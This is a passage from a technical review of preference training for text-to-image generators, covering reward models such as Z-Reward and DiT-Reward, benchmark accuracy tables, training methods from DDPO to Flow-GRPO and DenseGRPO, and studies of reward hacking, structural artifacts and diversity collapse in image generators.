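Each percentage is the share of image pairs in Jin and colleagues' internal test set that the model ordered as people did. Models that reasoned did better than those trained only on scores, but they also had a different training algorithm, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the last row, a small model trained to copy a stronger teacher without writing any reasoning beat the same small model with written reasoning by almost 5 points. When Jin and colleagues instead had the small model practise written reasoning under the teacher's guidance, it reached only 83.1%. Written reasoning seems useful for producing good training targets but unnecessary after that.

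The reward model goes "beyond scalar rewards", in the words of the paper's full title, but the generator still trains on one number. Jin and colleagues take the expected score on each of the four dimensions, combine the four into a single reward R, and send the gradient of R back through the denoising steps. Only the mean of each score distribution affects training, so an image that is certain to deserve a 4 is treated the same as one with even chances of a 3 and a 5.

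The distribution also doesn't record how much people disagreed about an image. Most training images had just one score per dimension, so the probabilities express the model's uncertainty about a single label. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators preferred images from the generator trained with Z-Reward to those from the starting model by a net 41.3% (the share of wins minus the share of losses). The comparison didn't include a generator trained on an ordinary scalar reward, so it shows that Z-Reward works as a reward, but not that it works because of the distributions.

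### DiT-Reward: the generator as scorer

Language-model developers build the reward model from the model being trained. Image developers mostly have not done this, because a generator outputs images and a reward model has to take them as input. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does reuse the generator. It starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose denoising network is a diffusion transformer (DiT) with 38 layers and about 8 billion parameters.

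The image first goes through the generator's own encoder to become a latent grid z₀. The network has only ever worked on noisy grids, so Yang and colleagues mix in a trace of random noise ε:

z = 0.995 · z₀ + 0.005 · ε

The noisy grid and the prompt then pass through the transformer as they would during generation. Yang and colleagues take the internal features at four of the layers instead of using the network's output to remove noise. Each layer has one vector of 2,432 numbers for every position in the picture. They average each layer's vectors over all positions, join the four averages into a list of 9,728 numbers, and feed it to an MLP that outputs the score. They train with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

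This design loses track of location when it averages the vectors that describe each part of the picture. A malformed hand that covers 1.6% of the picture contributes about 1.6% of the vectors in the average. Attention can spread information about the fault to other positions, so that information isn't necessarily lost, but nothing in the training requires the network to keep track of where the fault was.

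The generator's features already contain much information about quality. With the transformer frozen and only the MLP trained, accuracy on HPD v3 was 72.3%, well above PickScore's 65.6%, though PickScore was not trained on that dataset. Features from a single layer near the middle (layer 24) gave 72.0%, compared with 58.7% for the first layer. Training the whole network raised accuracy to 77.6%. A 2.5-billion-parameter generator, also fully trained, reached 71.5%.

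Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward on the same data as HPSv3, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, and DiT-Reward scores 0.2 to 1.6 points higher on four test sets. Speed may be the more practical advantage. If the generator in training uses the same latent grid as DiT-Reward, DiT-Reward can read the grid directly without decoding it into pixels. That takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. If the generator uses a different grid, DiT-Reward has to encode the finished image and needs 154 milliseconds.

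Training with it as the reward produced images that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated higher overall than those from training with HPSv3. The images matched their prompts slightly less well late in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that a generator's features contain more information about image structure, while a VLM's contain more about how well an image follows the text.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

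Yang and colleagues collected accuracy figures for the main single-score models on the test sets of four preference datasets. MPS in the table below is a CLIP-based scorer from 2024. The last row repeats the human agreement figures, whose definition differs by dataset.

| Scorer | HPD v3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, no preference training | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
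| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| People | 76.5% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model under the official protocol. Different handling of ties might explain part of the gap. If the lower figure is right, PickScore still has the best result on Pick-a-Pic, its own dataset, after three years.

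Scorers generally do best on the kind of data they trained on, and progress has been uneven. On the ImageReward test set, accuracy has risen by barely two points since 2023, even though backbones have become many times larger. Human disagreement limits how accurate a model can be, but that limit is higher than the 65.3% of pairs on which two annotators agree. If every pair split people 78 to 22, which fits that rate of agreement, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a random person's choice 78% of the time. On that assumption, current models predict a choice about as well as another annotator would, and they could still improve by some 10 points.

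PickScore was more accurate than humans at guessing which image a user preferred; the humans were right 68.0% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman, though the human guessers lacked the user's context. A better ceiling for accuracy would be how often users repeat their own choice when they see the same pair of images again.

Most of these test images are also old. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test that includes 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Nine VLMs first judged each candidate pair, and Hu and colleagues dropped the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated the rest. Hu and colleagues also removed pairs whose ratings varied widely or showed no clear preference. That left about half the pairs, on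 which the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time.

| Scorer on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* | Text-to-image accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

The top six are VLMs that were not trained on image preferences for this purpose. VQAScore is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. ImageReward, once a state-of-the-art scorer, now performs close to chance. The pairs are deliberately hard, so these figures are not comparable with those from the older test sets. The human figure is inflated because Hu and colleagues had already removed the pairs on which people disagreed. Still, differences in taste can't explain a gap of about 20 points on pairs with a clear human favourite. In the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench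 2* (2026), accuracy is lowest, between 47% and 66%, on prompts from WISE, which require knowledge about the world.

Hu and colleagues also found that, across the benchmark's tasks, VLM judges agreed with people less often when both outputs came from the same model, by up to 12 points. Reinforcement learning relies on such comparisons, since every image in a group comes from the generator being trained. A reward model may therefore be less reliable during training than its accuracy on pairs from different generators suggests.

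## Training the image generator on a single score

Once a reward model can score images, the generator has to learn from the scores. This last stage of RLHF needed more changes for images than the earlier stages, mainly because a diffusion model doesn't provide the probability of a finished picture. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways around this problem, most of which still reduce each picture to one number.

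### Copying the images that score well

One early method did not use reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated a set of images, scored them, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the high-scoring ones more strongly than the others.

They built about 2,700 prompts by combining an object with a number, a colour or a background, as in "two green dogs in a city", and generated 27,528 images. Labelers marked each image good or bad depending on whether it matched its prompt. They accepted 70.4% of the images that tested colour but only 34.4% of those that tested counting. A small network on top of CLIP then learned to predict these labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Its output r(x, z) for an image x and prompt z became the weight in the training loss:

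L = average of [−r(x, z) · log p(x | z)] over generated images + β · average of [−log p(x | z)] over real images

An image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. A bad image gets a weight near zero, so it has little effect on training and the generator doesn't learn to avoid it. The second term keeps the generator's output close to ordinary pictures. The exact value of log p(x | z) can't be computed, so training uses the usual denoising loss instead. Black and colleagues point out that the method therefore maximises the reward only very approximately.

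The real images substantially reduced the loss in image quality. Lee and colleagues measured quality with FID, a distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The original model had an FID of 13.97. Training only on the human-labelled images raised it to 26.59, adding 16,000 unlabelled generated images lowered it to 21.02, and adding 625,000 real images lowered it to 16.76. The average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.79.

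In half of the human comparisons, at least seven of nine raters thought the trained model matched the prompt better than the original did. A much simpler method came close. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards. At least seven of nine raters thought these matched the prompt better in 46% of comparisons, and image quality did not drop. Compared directly with this selection method, the trained model did better on matching the prompt (20% of comparisons to 10%) but worse on quality (3% to 20%). Selection requires generating extra images every time someone uses the model, but it is a strong baseline that many later papers leave out.

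Lee and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, though they expected it to do better than training on a fixed set of images because it trains on new images from the current model. A fixed set contains only what the original generator could produce.

### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

Two groups applied reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion in May 2023. Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, DPOK. Both treat each denoising step as a decision in which the generator uses the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy grid to choose the next grid. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the finished picture.

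Each step has an exact probability, because the sampler draws the next grid from a Gaussian distribution around a centre μ that the network predicts:

log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Here x_t is the grid at step t, c is the prompt, and σ_t is the spread. The gradient of the expected reward is then an average over sampled pictures:

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

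At each step, the sampler lands a little away from the centre by chance. If the finished picture x₀ scores well, the update moves each step's centre towards the grid the sampler chose at that step. A negative reward moves the centres away from those grids. The formula doesn't require a smooth reward, so the reward can be any number a program can compute. Black and colleagues used the size of the image file after JPEG compression.

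For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards than several rounds of reward-weighted training, whether the reward was for small files, large files or high LAION aesthetic scores. A DDPO variant that reuses each batch of images for several updates did slightly better. It multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio of the new probability to the old one and limits that ratio, as PPO does for language models.

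Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur during training. Stable Diffusion never produced a correct picture for "a dolphin riding a bike", so Black and colleagues reasoned that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. Pictures for the prompt did improve when they trained the model on many combinations of animals and activities. The improvement carried over to new animals and new activities, such as taking an exam. Almost all the pictures also became more like cartoons, which was not intended. Black and colleagues suspect that cartoons of animals doing human things were more common in the original training data, or that the VLM supplying the reward could recognise them more easily.

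Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original model. The penalty they wanted compares the two models' distributions over finished pictures, which nobody can compute directly, so they used an upper bound:

KL(finished pictures) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL(step t of the new model ‖ step t of the original) ]

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same spread and equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ_t², so calculating it takes little computation. If the sum is small, the distributions over finished pictures must also be close.

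In their first experiments, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". Reinforcement learning and supervised training each used 20,000 images. Eight raters preferred the images from reinforcement learning for both quality and match to the prompt. Training on 104 prompts from the MS-CoCo dataset raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, and training on 183 prompts from the DrawBench test set raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic scores barely changed. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as the training reward and tested on the training prompts, so these gains show that the method raises its reward but not how well the improvement generalises.

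Human judgements can correct what a generator learned from the web. In one of their examples, the original model often drew whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. ImageReward gave those pictures low scores. After training, the model drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is needed. Without it, Fan and colleagues got oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) leaves it out, citing an earlier finding that it makes no difference to final performance. The two results may be compatible if "performance" refers to the reward, since the penalty mainly protects qualities that the reward doesn't measure.

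### Sending the reward's gradient back through the generator

DDPO learns by trial and error. When the reward model supplies a gradient, developers can instead calculate how each weight in the generator affects the score:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂θ)

The first factor is how the score changes with each number in the image, and the second is how the image changes with the generator's weights θ. Clark and colleagues call their version of this method DRaFT. The full form, DRaFT-50, works backwards through all 50 denoising steps. It worked about equally well with a deterministic sampler and with one that adds noise.

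Sending the gradient back through every denoising step uses a lot of memory, because the intermediate results must be kept or recomputed. Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason and because the long calculation can become numerically unstable. Shorter versions use much less memory. DRaFT-K sends the gradient through only the last K steps. Xu and colleagues introduced a related method, ReFL, together with ImageReward. ReFL runs most of the denoising without tracking gradients, stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished picture in one jump, and sends the gradient back through that prediction only. The early steps, which settle much of the composition, get no direct gradient.

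Researchers disagree about how good these methods are. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), says they are faster and often give better final results. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which builds on preference pairs instead, calls them unstable and prone to over-optimising the reward. Both can be right, because a method that raises an imperfect score faster also leads to reward hacking sooner. The approach is still in use, and Jin and colleagues trained their generator this way with Z-Reward in 2026.

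Gradient methods also complicate the claim that a single score contains no information about location. The factor ∂r/∂x₀ has a separate value for every number in the image, so it can be large around a malformed hand and close to zero in the sky. However, these values describe which changes would raise the score, and the reward model learned to score from choices between whole pictures, with no label identifying the hand as the reason for a choice. If the model gives low scores to pictures with bad hands because they also tend to have dull lighting, following the gradient will brighten the lighting and leave the hand unchanged.

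### Learning directly from preference pairs

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, has the following loss for a preferred output w and a rejected output l:

−log σ( β · [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted this loss to diffusion models, for which π(w) is intractable. Their method is called Diffusion-DPO, and its derivation has four main steps:

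1. Replace the probability of the finished picture with the probability of the whole denoising path that produced it. This is a product of Gaussian steps, so its logarithm is a sum over the T steps.
2. The path is missing from the dataset, which stores only finished pictures. Add noise to each stored picture, as in ordinary diffusion training, and use the noisy versions as an approximation of the path.
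3. Pick one step at random and multiply by T, so that training doesn't have to process all the steps at once. Because −log σ is a convex function, averaging the loss over random steps gives an upper bound on the loss for the full sum (Jensen's inequality).
4. For Gaussian steps, the remaining log-ratios reduce to differences between squared errors in predicting the noise.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the resulting loss. In a shorter notation, it is:

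L = −log σ( −βTω · [ (e_w − e_w⁰) − (e_l − e_l⁰) ] )

The error e_w is the squared difference between the noise added to the preferred picture during training and the noise the current model predicts. The original model's error on the same noisy picture is e_w⁰, and e_l and e_l⁰ are the corresponding errors for the rejected picture. The factor ω depends on the noise level. The loss in effect uses these errors as a substitute for probability, since a model that denoises a picture well would also be fairly likely to produce it.

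Before training, the current and original models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the error on the preferred picture is 0.002 lower than the original model's and the error on the rejected picture is 0.001 higher. The bracket is then −0.003. If βTω is 1,000, the sigmoid is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

The loss is the same if the error on the preferred picture rises by 0.001 and the error on the rejected one rises by 0.004. The generator can therefore reduce the loss while getting worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Each squared error is also a sum over the whole latent grid, so if a picture was rejected because of a badly drawn hand, the loss pushes the generator away from the picture's sky as well.

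Human evaluators compared the trained version of Stable Diffusion XL with the standard model plus its separate refinement model, and preferred the trained version's images 69% of the time on a set of prompts called PartiPrompts. This is a strong result because the comparison included the refinement model. Diffusion-DPO also worked when an AI model supplied the preferences.

A comparison in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) suggests that the rejected pictures help. On Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.51 on ImageReward. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 0.58, and Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.76. The paper's own method, which also uses preference pairs, reached 0.86.

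Diffusion-DPO is simple and scales to large datasets. Its main drawback is that the pictures in those datasets usually come from other, often older generators, so the training compares pictures the current model might never make. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a variant called D3PO partly addresses this by taking the noisy grids from the generator's own sampling process.

### Adding randomness so that GRPO works

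The standard sampler of a flow-matching model adds no fresh noise, so DDPO in its original form has no random choices to strengthen and no simple step probabilities to use. Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by adding fresh noise at every step while correcting for its effect. In the form that *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) gives, the new step is:

x_next = x_det − (s² / 2t) · n + s · ε

Here x_det is the grid the deterministic sampler would produce, s is the amount of fresh noise, and ε is a random draw. The term n = x_t + (1 − t)·v is the network's current estimate of the starting noise, where v is the direction the network predicts. The step removes a little more of the estimated old noise and adds some new noise. With small steps, the two changes balance, so the grids at each noise level follow the same distribution as before. The generator should therefore produce the same overall range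 of pictures, even though individual pictures differ.

The amount of noise has to suit the task. Liu and colleagues control it with a setting called *a*. At 0.1, the samples varied too little and training was slow, while 0.7 worked well. Raising *a* to 1.0 brought no further improvement, and much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero.

With randomness in place, each step is again a Gaussian with a known probability, and GRPO can be used. PPO normally trains an additional network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO saves that memory by generating a group of pictures for the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average:

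advantage of image i = (reward of image i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for a portrait of a violinist, and the generator produces four pictures with these invented rewards:

| Image | Lighting | Hands | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Correct | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | Good | Six fingers | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | Flat | Correct | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
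| D | Flat | Six fingers | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Training makes the denoising steps of A and B more probable and those of C and D less probable. B's advantage of +0.45 applies to its entire grid, including the cells that contain the sixth finger. C's negative advantage likewise applies to the cells that contain its correct hands.

The two six-fingered pictures have a combined advantage of −0.89, and the two well-lit pictures have +1.79. The generator is therefore still pushed towards correct hands, but only half as strongly as towards good lighting. The two effects are easy to separate here because each combination of lighting and hands appears exactly once. In a real group, lighting and hands happen to vary together, along with hundreds of other features, and it can take many groups to separate their effects.

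Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.609, 0.607, 0.605 and 0.603 would give the same four advantages. A group of nearly identical pictures can therefore cause as large an update as a group with obvious differences, even if the reward model can't reliably distinguish the pictures.

The training objective for one step of one picture is:

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

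Here A is the advantage, ε is now a fixed limit, and ρ is the probability of the step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the picture. If ε is 0.2, making a step of image A more than 20% more probable brings no further gain until the generator produces new pictures. The KL penalty again depends on the distance between the centres that the current and original models predict.

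Generating groups of pictures takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues found that they could use 10 denoising steps during training and still use the usual 40 afterwards. The training pictures looked worse, but their relative rewards were still informative enough to train on, and training was more than four times faster.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards separately:

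| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | Object detector and fixed rules | 63% | 95% |
| Written text in the picture | Character edits needed to correct it | 59% | 92% |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The two most striking gains don't involve human feedback. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and an object detector finds three, a fixed rule sets the reward at 0.75. GenEval uses the same detector for the final test, so part of the improvement could come from learning what the detector recognises. Some of the improvement is clearly more general. After training on pictures with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score for placing objects correctly in two dimensions rose from 0.285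 to 0.545.

Only the PickScore result is RLHF in the usual sense. By PickScore's formula, an increase of 1.59 means a user would prefer the new picture to the old one about 83% of the time. PickScore was also the training reward, so this estimate is probably too high. Scores from two other preference models also rose, from 0.87 to 1.28 for ImageReward and from 3.33 to 3.66 for UnifiedReward. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted training and a version of DPO for flow models by a large margin.

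*DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month, applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow models, for images and video. It reports improvements of up to 181% over earlier methods across several benchmarks, but percentage gains in preference scores are hard to interpret because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes further uses of GRPO in generators that build a picture piece by piece. *Neighbor GRPO* keeps the deterministic sampler because it is more efficient, and gets its variation in other ways.

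### One score for many denoising steps

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of a picture the same advantage. If the early steps produce an excellent composition and a late step spoils the violinist's hand, the final reward reflects both, and all ten training steps receive it equally. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a severe credit-assignment problem.

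The shared score is probably best described as noisy, though *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it misleads training. Over enough pictures, a choice that tends to spoil hands will appear more often in pictures with below-average rewards, and training will make it less likely. But each picture takes a lot of compute, and one step has a small effect compared with the other nine combined.

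Their solution is to estimate how much each step changes the expected reward. Reward models can't judge a half-denoised grid reliably, because they learned from finished pictures. Deng and colleagues therefore use the fact that the deterministic sampler turns any grid into exactly one picture. For every intermediate grid, they finish the picture with that sampler and score the result. The reward for a step is the score after it minus the score before it:

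ΔR_t = R_{t−1} − R_t

For example, suppose a generation has only three steps and its starting noise would lead to a picture that scores 22.0. After the first random step the predicted picture scores 22.6, after the second it scores 22.5, and the finished picture scores 23.1. The rewards for the three steps are +0.6, −0.1 and +0.6, which add up to the total improvement, 1.1. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps credit for the final 23.1, while DenseGRPO gives the second step a negative reward and then compares each step's reward with those of the same step in the other pictures of the group.

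These step rewards also suggested that Flow-GRPO was adding too much noise at one of the last steps, where nearly every picture got worse. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses are roughly balanced and lowering it when they are not.

DenseGRPO raised PickScore to 24.64, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. It also scored higher on GenEval (97% versus 95%) and on written text (95% versus 92%). Step rewards without the noise adjustment also beat Flow-GRPO, so the improvement doesn't come from the noise adjustment alone. ImageReward was higher too (1.41 versus 1.28), but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.22 to 4.06, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks. These are automated scores, so they don't establish that people would prefer the pictures.

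The extra pictures take time to generate. Twenty training updates took 19 GPU-hours when Deng and colleagues finished each picture with all its remaining steps, and 11 when they finished it in a single step. The quick version did worse than Flow-GRPO because its pictures differed too much from the finished images that PickScore was trained on. Even with equal GPU time, the slow version gave the best results. Other papers on the same problem include *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026).

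DenseGRPO is "dense" in time. It gives each of the ten steps its own reward, but that reward still covers the entire grid. If a late step improves the lighting and damages the hand, its reward combines the two effects. Late steps mostly affect details, so knowing the step can narrow down the kind of change, but it doesn't reveal whether the change was in the hand or the violin beside it. Methods such as DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO have similar names but address a different problem, because they vary the reward across the picture.

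### Preference training in a released generator

Most of these experiments use openly available research models, some of them several years old. Developers of commercial generators have to decide whether the benefits justify the cost and the risk of reward hacking. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, decided that they do. According to the *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026), the company's June 2026 model, Krea 2, went through pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in that order. Krea therefore used the last two as complementary stages, although researchers often present them as alternatives.

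Krea also trained a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, again with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The training aimed partly for creative variation as well as image quality. Krea's developers worry that image generators have converged on a narrow range of default styles. They also avoided selecting pretraining images by aesthetic score, because such a score can treat deliberate blur as a defect.

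Krea 2 ranked among the top ten text-to-image models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The ranking reflects the data, the architecture and all five training stages, so it doesn't measure how much the preference training contributed. It does show that a competitive generator can include both kinds of preference training, which its developers considered worth the effort even though they distrusted a single standard of beauty.

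## How generators exploit a single score

Reward hacking affects image generators as well as language models. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be of lower quality. Training can also make a generator's images too similar, even if each one looks good. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this diversity collapse, and uses "semantic collapse" for images whose content has become unrecognisable. For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that heavier training against a learned reward first raised and then lowered the score from a more trusted "gold" reward model.

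### What different rewards did to the same generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open generator that builds a picture piece by piece, on several rewards. They ran about 3,000 training steps per reward and tracked eight automated scores.

| Training reward | What it measures | Effect on the pictures | Scores that fell |
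|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference, learned from HPD v2 | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours | Object correctness, match to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects | Preference, aesthetics, image quality |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned VLM thinks the picture matches the prompt | Simple scenes centred on the objects | Preference, aesthetics, image quality |
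| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both | Still oversaturated | Gains were steadier but moderate |

Each run mostly improved the scores closest to its own reward. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Disagreement between automated scores is weak evidence of hacking, because a plain, accurate picture may deserve a lower aesthetic score. GPT-4o's ratings of pictures on the WISE benchmark are more informative. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the HPS reward raised its aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47. The 1-billion-parameter version produced much worse pictures before training, and every reward raised its ratings for aesthetics, realism and consistency with the prompt. A crude reward can help a weak generator, so hacking may become more of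 a problem as generators improve.

### The artifacts that no reward penalised

Under all four rewards, the pictures had structural artifacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the reward models couldn't detect these faults. They assembled 202 pairs, each with a clean picture and a picture containing an artifact, both for the same prompt, and checked which one each model scored higher. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

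| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor gave the faulty picture the higher score more often than the clean one. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score more than 70% of the time. UnifiedReward tied on nearly half the pairs and was right on 78% of the rest. In GRPO, pictures with equal rewards get equal advantages, so a tie does not train the generator to remove the artifact.

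Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automated procedure adjusts the question rather than the VLM's weights, using about 200 labelled pictures to find the wording that best separates clean pictures from faulty ones. The final version lists things to look for, including irregular lighting and blending errors, with an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues report 80% accuracy but don't describe a separate test set, so accuracy may be lower on new pictures.

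Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 and the larger one's from 0.47 to 0.66. Adding it to each of the other rewards tested also raised realism. Aesthetic ratings fell in the HPS runs, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. AI models gave all of these ratings, and the study has no human comparison of the trained generators.

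ArtifactReward gives one number for the whole picture and doesn't indicate where the fault is. It still improved realism because it measured something the other rewards didn't.

### Why the pictures become alike

A generator can lose variety even if its reward model makes no mistakes. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which each picture's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and then normalised. If two pictures were equally likely before training and β is 0.001, a picture with a reward of 0.90 becomes about 22,000 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.89. As β approaches zero, the best generator in theory produces only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

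The training process can cause the same collapse when several outputs are equally good. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simple navigation task with four equally rewarding destinations and an exactly known reward. GRPO sent every run to the same destination. An outcome that happens to be slightly more common receives more reinforcement, which makes it more common still.

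### How well the KL penalty protects quality and variety

For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty. With the object-checking reward, GenEval accuracy reached 95% either way, but a separate image-quality score (DeQA) fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. The penalty also protected quality when the reward was for text written in the images.

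With PickScore as the reward and no penalty, quality scores stayed high, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Average quality scores don't reflect this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevents this collapse but lengthens training.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* measured diversity and found a much smaller benefit from the KL penalty. On its main diversity measure, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.647 before training, 0.376 after GRPO with PickScore, and 0.401 after GRPO with the penalty added. The penalty prevented only about 9% of the loss. One reason is that it acts only on pictures the generator still produces, so once a type of picture stops appearing during training, the penalty gives no signal to bring it back.

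Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, identify another weakness: the penalty acts on the denoising steps, not directly on the range of finished pictures. Their October 2026 method, DFR, keeps the penalty and adds a bonus based on the pictures themselves. In one version, it is:

bonus for a picture = average distance to the generator's other pictures − average distance to the original model's pictures

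All the pictures are for the same prompt, and the distances are between their latent grids. The first term rewards a picture for differing from the others. The second discourages the generator from doing this by making pictures unlike anything the original model would make. Other versions compare average image features with the original model's, or reward variety directly using DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements.

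Passaro and colleagues compared generators at equal reward because otherwise a method could appear to preserve more variety just by learning less. The table shows DreamSim diversity on the GenEval test prompts, where higher scores mean more varied images.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Diversity at GenEval 95% | Diversity at GenEval 96% |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only, β = 1 | 0.163 | Not reached |
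| KL penalty only, β = 2 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| KL penalty only, β = 3 | 0.184 | Not reached |
| KL penalty only, β = 4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| DFR, distances between latent grids | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| DFR, average features | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| DFR, DreamSim diversity | 0.218 | 0.225 |

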